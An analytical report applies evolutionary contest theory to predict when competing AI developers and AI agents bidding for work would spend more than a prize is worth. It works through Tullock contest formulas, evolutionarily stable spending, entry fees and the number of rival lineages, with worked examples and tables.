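# Predicting wasteful escalation among AI systems and developers with evolutionary contest models

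## What a contest is and who competes in AI

Evolutionary contest theory is a branch of game theory that studies rivals who spend money or effort to win a prize and cannot recover what they spend. Rivals who do better than the others pass on their spending habits. The theory's best-known result is that a small group of rivals can end up spending more in total than the prize is worth. Economists developed the theory to explain lobbying, and borrowed the idea of selection from biology. Whether it also describes AI companies and the AI systems they build depends on how closely their competition resembles the model.

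OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both sell to businesses, and a business that moves its programming work to one often takes it from the other. In June 2026 Dong Jing (董静), relaying a report by The Information for the Chinese finance site Wallstreetcn, wrote that both companies were moving to lease their own data centers. OpenAI was negotiating for a planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio. Anthropic had signed more than ten non-binding letters of intent for over one gigawatt and was aiming for at least ten gigawatts, roughly the power supply of ten cities the size of San Francisco. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from the company's stock-market prospectus that Anthropic owes much of its committed cloud spending regardless of usage, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

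### The basic vocabulary

A *contest* is a competition in which every rival spends to win a prize and nobody gets the spending back. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, losing bidders keep their money. The *prize*, V, is the value the rivals compete for. The basic model holds V fixed, so spending changes only who gets it. Data centers fit this definition only partly, because some of their cost is the cost of serving customers, and only the part that goes into winning customers from rivals is contest spending.

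The usual link between spending and winning is a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. In the notation of Leininger's *Is it really Overdissipation?* (2019), if n rivals spend x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, rival i wins with probability

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{x_1^r + x_2^r + \dots + x_n^r}$$

and expects a payoff of $p_i V - x_i$, its chance of winning times the prize, less its own spending. The exponent r is the *decisiveness* of the contest: how strongly a lead in spending turns into a lead in winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and two rivals spend 30 and 20. With r = 1 the odds are proportional to spending, so the bigger spender wins 60 percent of the time. With r = 2 the figure is 69 percent and with r = 4 it is 84 percent. With r = ½ the same lead buys only 55 percent. A higher r brings the contest closer to winner-take-all.

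The formula covers two kinds of contest with the same expected payoffs. In a *lottery contest*, one rival wins the whole prize with probability $p_i$. In a *share contest*, each rival receives a share of the prize, which is proportional to its spending when $r = 1$. A single contract is usually a lottery, while a market with many customers looks more like a share contest.

*Dissipation* is total spending by all the rivals as a fraction of the prize. In the example they spend a total of 50 on a prize of 100, so dissipation is 50 percent. *Overdissipation* means that expected total spending is greater than the prize. Rivals who choose their spending at random, or who do not know how many others will compete, can spend more than the prize in one unlucky round even though they spend less than it on average, and this does not count as overdissipation here. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests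 with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) distinguishes such rounds from overspending that the rivals' rules produce in expectation.

### Two standards of stability

The model predicts the rivals' spending by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no rival can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice. With the same prize of 100 and r = 1, it is a Nash equilibrium for both rivals to spend 25, which leaves each with an expected payoff of 25 after subtracting its spending. If one rival raises its spending to 30, it wins more often, but its expected payoff falls to about 24.5. If it cuts its spending to 20 instead, its expected payoff also falls slightly.

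Evolutionary selection does not require such a calculation. Rivals follow different spending rules, and the rules that do better spread because their users survive, attract imitators or produce copies of themselves. The corresponding stable rule is a *finite-population evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. When all other rivals follow it, a single deviator never earns more than they do. This test compares the deviator's payoff with its rivals' payoffs, not with what the deviator would have earned by following the rule. It therefore depends on *relative payoff*, a rival's payoff minus the average payoff of the others.

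Spending 25 each fails this test. If one rival raises its spending to 30, its own payoff falls by about half a point, but its opponent's falls from 25 to about 20.5, so the rival that spent more ends up about four points ahead. Biologists use the term *spite* for accepting a loss in order to cause others a larger one. The term doesn't imply malice, and a rule can be spiteful even if nobody who follows it knows that rivals exist.

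### From lobbying to evolution

The literature starts with Tullock's 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Economists at the time kept finding that monopolies and tariffs cost society very little. Tullock argued that their studies left out the resources people use up in trying to obtain such privileges. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper published as an article the next year, developed this into the full-dissipation hypothesis, which holds that firms seeking a monopoly spend until the last dollar adds only a dollar of expected value, and that together they spend the entire monopoly profit. An earlier estimate had put the loss from monopoly in American manufacturing at 0.1 percent of national product. Posner's formula gave 3.4 percent from the same data, though he did not trust the data.

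Tullock's 1980 model undercut the hypothesis. With a limited number of rational rivals, spending in Nash equilibrium is normally less than the prize and never more. The pattern seems robust. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that two evenly matched rivals who fight over many rounds never spend the prize's full value between them in equilibrium, provided that the contest can be settled in some finite number of rounds.

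Overdissipation entered contest theory through biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability in 1973 for populations so large that one individual's effect on the rest is negligible. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept to small populations and found that stable behavior is spiteful, more so the smaller the population. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2001), in *Evolutionary Rent-Seeking*, applied this to Tullock's contest and announced an "overdissipation law". The central finding of the 2004 journal version, *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, is that evolutionarily stable spending always exceeds Nash spending, and exceeds the prize when r is above 1 and within the range for which the model has a stable solution.

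Leininger, one of the three authors, later questioned whether this spending should be called excessive, arguing that in nature the winner gains at the losers' expense. Each rival is therefore fighting both to win V and to avoid the loss it would suffer if another rival won. Measured against that larger stake, the stable level of spending is no longer excessive, although the amount spent is the same.

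### Three arenas in AI

In this report, a *developer* is an organization that builds AI models, and an *agent* is an AI system that acts on its own in a task or market. A *lineage* is a set of AI systems descended from a common model, prompt or design that inherit its way of spending resources. A thousand agents running on the same model with the same prompt may count as one lineage.

**Chips and power.** Developers compete for processors and for sites with an electricity supply. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to use until builders finish the gigawatt projects. Raising money early also helps a developer get capacity before its rival. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) presented the race to go public as a race for first access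 to chips, data centers and talent.

This only partly matches a contest, though. A developer that loses a site to a rival does not pay the rent on it, but it cannot recover what it spent to get near the front of the queue, such as the cost of negotiating teams, site surveys and raising money in a hurry. Rivalry is also not the only motive. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* traced the deals to unexpected customer demand.

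Budget rules, such as "reserve capacity years ahead of demand" or "match the rival's gigawatts", could spread from one developer to another. Financing methods can spread too. According to Dong, Google was discussing a guarantee for Anthropic's lease payments while Nvidia discussed one for OpenAI's. That might be imitation, or two companies with the same credit problem might have found the same solution.

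**Users.** Developers also compete for subscribers and business customers by spending on research, training runs and sales. Of the spending in all three arenas, research spending fits the contest model best, because an AI model costs the same to develop whether it keeps its customers or loses them to a better one. Research spending is also large. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for future models as on serving its existing customers.

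The prize is revenue, and it seems to depend on how a model compares with its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were less competitive with OpenAI's. This is one commentator's reading of one quarter, and seasonal demand may also have contributed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) formalizes the same idea in a model where each developer divides costly investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding to maximize its expected win rate in head-to-head comparisons.

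Developers can easily copy each other's pricing policies. Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, and any rival can do the same. The discount is not contest spending, because the developer gives it only to customers it has won and the customer keeps the benefit. Training methods can spread through publications and staff who change employers. Model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, can spread when a developer releases them for download.

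**Tasks and contracts.** Agents can compete for paid work. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast economy of agents that transact with each other too fast for people to supervise. A small part of it already exists. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, described a network on which agents settle tiny payments and build reputations.

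Most of the detail about how AI agents compete for work comes from simulations. In *Diagon* (2026), a testbed for agent labor markets, agents submit sealed bids with a price and a written proposal, and the winner chooses how capable a model and how much reasoning to use on the job. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), agents bid for up to five jobs a round, train to improve their skills and see a ranking of everyone's earnings. A losing agent cannot recover the computing it used for its proposal or the training it did, but a low price costs it nothing unless it wins. This kind of market can avoid serious waste. In the simulated news market of *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), the agents and the platform all made a profit.

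Inheritance is most literal among agents, since an operator can copy a successful one exactly. The copy may carry over the system prompt (the standing instructions that an agent receives before its task), the model weights, or both. The agents in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* share their base instructions, while most of those in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* share a model and differ in their prompts. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees, and the researchers then re-ran the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. If that also holds for spending, then counting prompts would overstate the number of lineages. This is only a hint, because trading books is very different from fighting over a prize.

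### The prediction and its premises

The overdissipation result is a theorem about Tullock's contest, and extending it to AI is an inference. Most existing models of AI competition take a different approach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the economics of patent races and treats the contest as one of developers' reasons to hurry, along with impatience and the danger they impose on everyone else. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* notes that its model is a kind of contest, but the developers in it choose their investments deliberately, and the model does not include selection.

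AI developers or agents will come to spend more on winning a prize than it is worth if four premises hold.

1. **Few lineages.** The number of separately inherited ways of spending is small. As it grows, Gu and colleagues show, evolutionarily stable spending falls toward the Nash level. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think it likely that many agents will run on a few similar models, because so few organizations can afford to build the best ones, but they add that newcomers have recently managed it more cheaply.

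2. **A decisive contest.** Decisiveness r is above 1, so that spending 10 percent more than a rival improves the odds by more than 10 percent. Market shares alone cannot settle this. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* finds usage spreading out across developers, which might mean that a lead buys little. It might equally mean that the developers are evenly matched, since equal spending gives equal shares at any value of r.

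3. **Selection on relative success.** The spending rules that spread are those whose users do better than their rivals, even at a cost to themselves. Fierce competition is not enough. Hammond and colleagues separate competitive pressure, which can exist where nobody adapts, from selection, which requires that developers, users or regulators keep some systems and discard or copy others.

4. **A fixed prize.** Spending moves V from one rival to another without making it larger. This is the premise most obviously in trouble at present. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300 percent on a year earlier, by Kahn's account, and it is hard to see how all of that could have come out of competitors' sales.

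## Why selection on relative success raises spending

A rival that maximizes only its own payoff ignores the harm its spending does to the others. Under selection on relative success, that harm improves its standing. This effect accounts for the whole gap between Nash spending and evolutionarily stable spending.

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize V in Tullock's contest with decisiveness r. All but one of them spend x. The remaining rival, the deviator, spends y, so its chance of winning is

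$$p(y) = \frac{y^r}{y^r + (n-1)x^r}$$

### Nash spending

The deviator expects a payoff of $p(y)V - y$. Another dollar of spending is worthwhile as long as it adds more than a dollar to $p(y)V$, so at the best level of spending it adds exactly a dollar. The chance of winning rises with spending at the rate

$$p'(y) = \frac{r(n-1)\,y^{r-1}x^r}{\left(y^r + (n-1)x^r\right)^2}$$

In a Nash equilibrium between equal rivals nobody wants to move away from x, so the best y must be x itself. Putting y = x into the formula reduces the rate to $r(n-1)/(n^2x)$. Multiplying by V and setting the result equal to one dollar gives

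$$x_{Nash} = \frac{(n-1)\,rV}{n^2}$$

Together the rivals spend $(n-1)rV/n$. This total can never exceed the prize. If it did, at least one rival would lose money on average, and Leininger (2008) points out in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* that this rival would do better by spending nothing.

The option of quitting also means that the formula fails if the contest is too decisive. When everyone spends $x_{Nash}$, each rival's expected payoff is $V/n - (n-1)rV/n^2$, which is negative when r is greater than n/(n−1). This limit is 2 for two rivals and 1.5 for three. Above it, no equilibrium exists in which all the rivals spend the same definite amount.

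### Evolutionarily stable spending

Under the condition that Schaffer proposed for small populations, what matters is the deviator's lead over any one of the others:

$$D(y) = \big[p(y)V - y\big] - \big[q(y)V - x\big], \qquad q(y) = \frac{x^r}{y^r + (n-1)x^r}$$

Here q(y) is each other contestant's chance of winning. A deviator that also spends x has a lead of zero. For x to be stable, no other y can give a deviator a positive lead, so D(y) must reach its maximum at y = x.

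Near that point, an extra dollar raises the deviator's own chance by $r(n-1)/(n^2x)$, exactly as in the Nash calculation. Since all the chances add up to one, the other n − 1 rivals lose that much between them, and each of them loses $r/(n^2x)$. The deviator's lead grows by its own gain plus one opponent's loss:

$$\frac{r(n-1)}{n^2x} + \frac{r}{n^2x} = \frac{r}{nx}$$

Multiplying by V and again setting the result equal to one dollar gives

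$$x_{ESS} = \frac{rV}{n}$$

In the solution that Hehenkamp and colleagues published in 2004, total spending is rV, whatever the number of rivals. This is n/(n−1) times Nash spending, so two rivals spend twice as much as in Nash equilibrium and ten rivals spend 11 percent more. The difference is smaller if the contestants come from a larger population, but Leininger (2003) showed in *On evolutionarily stable behavior in contests* that an evolutionarily stable strategy in a contest never coincides with Nash equilibrium.

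The rivals spend rV in total. If r is above 1, this is more than the prize is worth, which is called overdissipation, and each rival expects to lose $(r-1)V/n$. If r = 1, they spend exactly what the prize is worth and break even on average. If r is below 1, they keep part of the prize's value.

The calculation so far shows only that small deviations don't pay, but Gu and colleagues prove that large ones don't either. When r is at most 1, the deviator's lead has a single peak, at x. When r is above 1, the lead curves upward at low levels of spending before it curves downward, so the only other possible maximum is at y = 0. A deviator that spends nothing earns nothing, while each of the others earns $V/(n-1) - rV/n$. That is at least zero when r is at most n/(n−1), so the evolutionary solution holds over the same range as the Nash solution. At the upper end of the range, total spending is nV/(n−1),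 so two rivals can together spend up to twice the prize, and three up to one and a half times.

Selection on relative success works against a truce among some of the rivals, just as it works against restraint by one. Leininger's *Fending off one means fending off all* proves that a rule which withstands one deviator withstands any number of them in a class of games that includes Tullock's contest. In these games, a rival's payoff depends on its own effort and on everyone's combined effort, and extra effort is less rewarding when combined effort is higher. Suppose three rivals compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1.5. Each spends 50 and expects to lose about 17. If two of them agree to cut their spending to 25, they each expect to lose only about 4, but the third, still spending 50, expects to gain about 9. Because the two that cut their spending do worse than the third, selection eliminates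 their rule.

### An example with two rivals

With a prize of 100, two rivals and r = 1.5, the formulas give Nash spending of 37.5 each and evolutionarily stable spending of 75 each. The table shows what the two rivals, A and B, can expect at these and some other spending levels.

| A spends | B spends | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 75 | 75 | −25 | −25 |
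| 37.5 | 75 | −11.4 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 75 | −39.4 | −35.6 |

When A and B each spend 75, they spend 150 in total to compete for 100, and each loses 25 on average. If A cuts its spending to 37.5, its chance of winning falls from 50 to about 26 percent, but its expected loss shrinks to about 11.4. B now wins about 74 percent of the time without spending more, and its expected loss shrinks to about 1.1. The cut is sensible judged by A's own results, which improve by 13.6, but it improves B's by 23.9. If the rival with the worse result then goes out of business or copies the other's spending rule, A's restraint disappears.

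Quitting has the same effect, but stronger. A would break even instead of losing 25, but B would gain 25 by winning the prize of 100 after spending 75. Spending also has a ceiling. If A raises its spending to 100, it wins more often but loses more than B, because the extra chance of winning no longer covers the extra cost, even when B's loss counts in A's favor.

High spending can also take over when spending starts low. If A and B each spend 37.5, each gains 12.5. If A then doubles its spending to 75, A loses 1.1 and B loses 11.4. Doubling is a bad decision for A's own earnings, because A earns more by spending 37.5 than 75 whichever of the two amounts B spends. But whenever one rival spends 37.5 and the other spends 75, the one that spends 75 loses less.

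Schaffer's condition can hold even when no one makes a profit. Rivals that lose 25 in every contest need money from somewhere else, such as investors or another line of business, and the model does not include that source.

### Spite without hostility

Spending 75 is spiteful in the biologists' sense, but the calculation does not depend on motive. A manager might budget three quarters of a contract's value to ruin a competitor or because they overestimate the chance of winning. Either way, the budget has the same results and is equally likely to spread.

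*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that when firms have market power, those that maximize profit are not always the most likely to survive. Economists had long relied on selection to conclude the opposite. Milton Friedman argued that they could safely assume that firms maximize profit, because firms that failed to do so would not survive. But a firm with market power can give up some profit, and so reduce its own chance of survival, while harming its profit-maximizing competitors more, which leaves it more likely to survive than they are. A firm that is too small to affect its competitors cannot do this.

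The argument applies beyond Tullock's formula. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if a player using it never ends up with less than the opponent. Spending 75 is insuperable in the two-rival example. Chalub and Souza prove that every symmetric two-player game with a finite number of basic options has an insuperable strategy, that it is usually not a Nash equilibrium, and that in very small populations it is the most likely result of selection when payoffs determine reproduction.

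In one of their illustrations, which involves no fighting, each member of a group can pay one dollar into a common pool. An organizer multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the members, including those who paid nothing. If there are three members and the organizer multiplies the pool by four, a member who contributes a dollar gets about $1.33 of it back, so contributing is profitable whatever the others do. But a member who keeps the dollar receives the same share of the pool as everyone else and finishes a dollar ahead of each contributor. Selection on relative success therefore favors keeping the dollar, even though paying it in would make that member richer.

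Chalub and Souza also argue that the behavior of animals and people often falls between Nash equilibrium and the insuperable strategy. If that holds for contests too, spending would often fall between 37.5 and 75, which makes 75 the upper end of a range rather than a forecast.

The result does not require rivals who follow fixed budgets and cannot think. In 2008, Leininger tested it with rivals who calculate perfectly but differ in what they want. One maximizes its own payoff, and the other maximizes its lead over the first. With r equal to 1, as in the opening example, and a prize of 100, the self-interested rival spends about 22 and the one that wants the lead spends about 44. After subtracting what they spend, the self-interested rival earns about 11 and the other earns about 22. The rival that wants the lead earns more partly because the self-interested one responds to its heavy spending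 by spending slightly less than the 25 it would otherwise have spent.

If earnings decide which goals spread, the goal of getting ahead of rivals will spread. When only two rivals exist, both end up with this goal and each spends 50, as the formula rV/n predicts. Leininger proves for two-player contests with r = 1 that selection among goals produces the same spending as selection among budgets, whatever the size of the population. In an infinitely large population, plain self-interest wins. Rational calculation therefore does not prevent high spending if selection has already shaped the goal. An instruction to an AI agent to beat its competitors rather than make money would be a goal of this kind.

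### When the costs fall differently

The result depends heavily on losers being unable to recover their spending. Shunda (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests*, studied a version of Tullock's contest in which only the winner pays its bid. Evolutionarily stable bids are still higher than Nash bids, but the rivals never spend more than the prize. In the two-rival example, a similar calculation to the one above gives a Nash bid of about 43 and an evolutionarily stable bid of 60. Because only the winner pays, total spending is 60 on a prize of 100, compared with 150 in the ordinary contest.

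AI agents that bid for jobs face both kinds of cost. Only the winner bears the cost of a low price, but every bidder pays for its own proposal. Agents should therefore waste much less when they compete mainly on price than when they compete through long proposals.

Uncertainty about who will compete also reduces the waste. Gu and colleagues let each rival take part with a fixed probability and find that evolutionarily stable spending is still n/(n−1) times Nash spending, but expected total spending is lower. In the two-rival example, the expected total is 150 times the square of the probability of taking part, so it exceeds the prize only if that probability is above about 82 percent.

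An entry fee has the opposite effect. When rivals can choose whether to pay a fixed fee to compete, Gu and colleagues find that overdissipation can occur at any level of decisiveness the model covers, even below 1. Suppose three rivals compete for 100 with r = 0.75 and an entry fee of 20. Each pays the fee and spends another 25, so together they spend 135 and each loses about 12 on average. A rival that stayed out would lose nothing, but it would fall behind the other two, who would share the prize and gain 5 each on average. In Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the fee would lead rivals to stay out some of the time, and total expected spending would remain below the prize.

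This weakens one of the premises behind the prediction for AI. A developer has to train a competitive model before it can compete for most customers, which resembles paying an entry fee. If the fee is large enough, but not so large that it keeps most rivals out, a contest can still cost more than it is worth even when outspending rivals gives little advantage.

### Whether "overdissipation" is the right word

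Leininger showed in 2003 that rational, self-interested rivals would also spend rV/n if losing were more expensive. In a *transfer contest* the losers have to pay for the winner's prize. A tariff is one example, because it moves income to a protected industry from other people, who bear the cost whether or not they lobbied against it. If the losers share the cost of V equally, each of them pays V/(n−1) on top of what it has already spent. A rival then expects

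$$p_iV - (1-p_i)\frac{V}{n-1} - x_i \;=\; p_i\,\frac{nV}{n-1} - x_i - \frac{V}{n-1}$$

The last term is the same whatever the rival does, so it does not affect the decision. The remaining terms are the payoff in an ordinary contest for a prize of nV/(n−1). Putting that larger prize into the Nash formula gives rV/n, the evolutionarily stable level.

In the example, the winning rival gains 100 and the other loses 100, so winning is worth 200 more than losing. Nash spending on a prize of 200 with r = 1.5 is 75 each. Neither rival can do better by quitting. A rival that spends 75 expects to lose 75 overall, since its equal chances of gaining and losing 100 cancel out, but a rival that spends nothing is certain to lose 100.

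Leininger, who calls the debate about overdissipation "somewhat contrived", objected to the word in 2019 because the rivals are competing for a stake of nV/(n−1), which is larger than the prize V. Total evolutionarily stable spending never exceeds that stake, however decisive the contest. The rivals in the example together spend 150 on a stake of 200, so they dissipate 75 percent of it.

The case for keeping the word appears in a paper that Leininger co-wrote with Gu and colleagues a year earlier. They measure spending against V because it matters to the players whether the expected revenue from winning covers their spending. The larger stake explains why each rival spends so much, but it does not add to the revenue. An investor in both companies would have paid 150 for 100, losing 50 whatever the companies' incentives were.

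If we take the transfer contest literally, the waste is greater. In the ordinary contest, the two rivals spend 150 and receive a prize of 100 from outside, so together they are 50 poorer. In the transfer contest, the loser provides the winner's 100, so together they are 150 poorer. Leininger's argument convincingly explains why a single rival would not want to spend less, but it does not justify the total spending, and V remains the better benchmark for judging waste.

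The transfer contest may nevertheless describe some competition between AI developers quite directly, namely when both have existing customers and the winner takes over the loser's. If each developer's customers are worth 100, each has 200 at stake, because it can gain its rival's 100 or lose its own, and it loses its own if it stops spending. By contrast, if one developer holds a contract worth 100 and a rival tries to take it, each has only 100 at stake. With r = 1.5, ordinary self-interest would lead two developers with 200 at stake to spend 75 each, with no selection involved. Heavy spending by two established developers is therefore weak evidence of selection on relative success, since fear of losing existing customers could produce the same spending.

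## How the number of rival lineages changes spending

In the calculations so far, all rivals competed in the same contest, so n was both the number of bidders for a prize and the size of the population in which spending rules spread. For AI agents, these two numbers can differ greatly. Two agents might bid for a contract while hundreds of others bid elsewhere, and an operator deciding which agent to copy can compare them all. Schaffer's definition of stability allows for contests smaller than the population. From here on, m is the number of rivals in one contest and N is the number in the population, each with its own spending rule.

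### Few bidders or few lineages

Suppose each contest draws m of the N rivals at random. A deviator spends y against m − 1 opponents who each spend x. Any other rival that competes faces the deviator with probability (m−1)/(N−1), and otherwise the deviator's spending doesn't affect it. So when the deviator is compared with a typical rival, only that fraction of the harm it does to an opponent counts.

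An extra dollar changes the chances of winning exactly as before, with m in place of n, so the deviator's lead grows by

$$\frac{r(m-1)}{m^2x} + \frac{m-1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{r}{m^2x} = \frac{r(m-1)}{m^2x}\cdot\frac{N}{N-1}$$

Multiplying by V and setting the result equal to one dollar gives

$$x_{ESS} = \frac{(m-1)\,rV}{m^2}\cdot\frac{N}{N-1}$$

This matches the formula Leininger gave in 2008 and credited to Hehenkamp and colleagues. It equals Nash spending multiplied by N/(N−1). If everyone competes in the same contest (m = N), it reduces to the earlier result, rV/N.

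The table applies it to contests between two rivals for a prize of 100.

| Population N | Each spends (r = 1) | Total (r = 1) | Total (r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 75 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 55.6 | 83.3 |
| 1,000 | 25.0 | 50.1 | 75.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 25 | 50 | 75 |

Every row has two bidders per contest. Spending far exceeds the Nash level only when the population is small, so having two agents bid for each job does not by itself put a market in danger. With r = 1.5, overdissipation occurs with two or three lineages and disappears at four.

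A more decisive contest raises these totals up to a limit. With two bidders, the formula holds up to r = 2, where total spending is N/(N−1) times the prize. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, found the same expected total when the biggest spender always wins, however many rivals meet in each contest. Average total spending can therefore exceed the prize by at most 11 percent with ten lineages, and by at most 0.1 percent with a thousand.

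The goals that selection favors change in the same way. Leininger calculated that in two-player contests with r = 1, a rival with the evolutionarily stable goal subtracts 1/(N−1) of its opponent's payoff from its own, where N is the population size. In a population of two, the rival values a dollar lost by its opponent as much as a dollar it gains itself. In a population of ten, it values that loss at 11 cents.

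Changing the population size can also have a more abrupt effect. In a numerical example by Chalub and Souza, pairs of animals dispute something worth 3. A Dove gives way to a Hawk, while two Hawks fight, which reduces their combined payoff by 10. In Nash equilibrium, animals play Hawk 30 percent of the time. In populations of up to 13, a single Hawk is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone, but in larger populations it is less likely. That threshold depends on the example's payoffs and rules of reproduction, so it can't be used to predict a threshold for AI lineages.

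### Whose results count

N is easy to define in a model and harder to find in a market. Ireland separates the deviator's direct opponents from outsiders who watch the results and learn from them. If people deciding which rule to follow give a weight ρ to the direct opponents and the rest to outsiders, the effective population is

$$N = 1 + \frac{m-1}{\rho}$$

Suppose two developers compete for a customer and investors judge each of them only against the other. Then ρ = 1 and N = 2, and with r = 1 and a prize of 100, stable spending is 50 each. If investors instead give half the weight to companies in similar but separate markets, N rises to 3 and stable spending falls to 37.5 each.

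Memory of past results has much the same effect as outside comparison. If investors also consider results from before anyone deviated, and weight them nine tenths as heavily as current ones, Ireland's formula gives two rivals an effective population of 2.9. A board that remembers when the business was profitable therefore helps limit escalation, at least if it treats those earlier results as relevant.

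Outsiders might also refuse to copy a company that has just gone bankrupt. Ireland examined a mild version of this objection by capping each rival's spending at the value of the prize, since spending more would guarantee a loss. In contests that the biggest spender always wins, the cap changes the pattern of bids but not average spending. However, a rival can stay within the cap and still lose money almost every time.

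### When every rival competes for the same prize

Frontier developers are closer to the case m = N, because they seek many of the same customers and chips. Total evolutionarily stable spending then stays at rV, while Nash spending rises with the number of rivals. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, the Nash total is 50 for two rivals, 67 for three and 90 for ten. Leininger showed in 2019 that the Nash total approaches rV as the number of rivals grows.

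The two standards therefore give different predictions about consolidation. If ten rivals merge into two, the Nash total falls from 90 to 50. Under selection on relative success, the total stays at 100, because each remaining rival spends 50 instead of 10. Having fewer rivals doesn't raise the evolutionary total at a given r, but it does let the model cover more decisive contests, where the total is higher.

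Wärneryd (2012), in *The evolution of preferences for conflict*, reached a similar result for a class of conflict models in which selection acts on preferences. Total effort is the same in finite populations of any size, but individuals in larger populations find effort more burdensome.

*Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at one population size, in which four people competed repeatedly for shares of 100 lab dollars, with r = 1. Nash spending is 18.75 each and evolutionarily stable spending is 25. After each round there was a 10 percent chance that a newcomer would replace that round's lowest earner. Average spending came close to 25. One reason may be that 25 is a safe choice. Duffy and colleagues prove that a rival who spends 25 never earns less than the average of the others, whatever they do.

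The experiment did not vary the number of rivals, so it can't confirm that total spending stays constant. The high spending also may not be due to selection, because participants spent even more in a control version where chance alone decided who left.

Gu and colleagues proved that when each potential rival takes part with a fixed probability below 1, expected total spending is no longer constant but rises with the number of potential rivals. If r = 1, the prize is 100 and each takes part half the time, their formula gives an expected total of 25 for two potential rivals, 41 for three and 86 for ten. With two, there is no competition in three quarters of the rounds because at most one rival takes part.

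### The cost of getting in

Rivals may also choose whether to pay an entry fee and compete. As in the earlier example with a fee of 20, selection on relative success can favor entering even at a loss. Gu and colleagues proved that the evolutionarily stable probability of entry is never below the Nash probability, and is higher whenever rivals in the Nash equilibrium would sometimes stay out.

In their example, with three potential rivals, a prize of 1 and r = 0.75, overdissipation occurs for fees between about 0.083 and 0.607. The next table shows four cases calculated from their formulas, with the example rescaled to a prize of 100. Total spending includes the fees.

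| Entry fee | Nash: chance of entry | Nash: expected total | ESS: chance of entry | ESS: expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 65 | 100% | 90 |
| 25 | 79% | 99 | 100% | 150 |
| 50 | 44% | 82 | 56% | 122 |
| 70 | 24% | 56 | 31% | 79 |

Expected spending exceeds the prize of 100 only when the fee is between 8.3 and 60.7. Below that range, three fees plus 75 of competitive spending total less than 100. Above it, rivals stay out so often that expected spending falls below 100. Spending peaks at 150 when the fee is 25, the highest fee at which all three rivals always enter. This peak is again N/(N−1) times the prize, and the formulas give that maximum for any number N of potential rivals. Large overdissipation therefore requires few lineages, even with an entry fee.

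For an AI developer, the entry fee is only the cost of training a model good enough for customers to consider. Anything it spends beyond that to outdo its rivals is ordinary contest spending. Published accounts rarely separate the two, and Kahn's figure for Anthropic's computing on future models covers both.

The comparison should also count the prize only until a developer's model falls too far behind to sell, because the developer must then pay the fee again. The prize is what customers are worth over that period, minus the cost of serving them. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers compete for customers worth $30 billion over one generation of models, and that r = 0.75. Overdissipation would then occur if the minimum training cost were between $2.5 billion and $18.2 billion per developer. This range is wide, so the result depends much less on an exact estimate of training costs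 than on whether selection acts on relative success.

Cheaper training would reduce the waste in this example. If the fee falls from 25 to 5 and no new rivals appear, total spending falls from 150 to 90. Rivals in the model decide whether to enter without knowing who else will, but a newcomer to AI can see which companies already sell good models and which are building data centers, and can stay out.

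### What counts as one AI lineage

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all those agents followed the same rule for using resources, they would count as one lineage.

For contest spending, two systems belong to the same lineage if a change in one's spending rule carries over to the other. By this test, developers that set their own budgets are separate lineages, and there are only a few at the frontier. Fine-tuned variants, which are models with extra training for a particular use, are harder to count. A variant trained to write legal documents may keep the original model's way of bidding for work, so a hundred such variants could be one lineage. But two identical models with different instructions about how much to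 spend are two lineages if they follow those instructions.

The number of rival lineages can also change suddenly. Lo and Zhao point out that a fault in shared weights or infrastructure can hit many agents of one lineage at once. If every contest is between two agents from different lineages, with r = 1 and a prize of 100, losing one of three lineages raises stable spending from 37.5 to 50 per agent.

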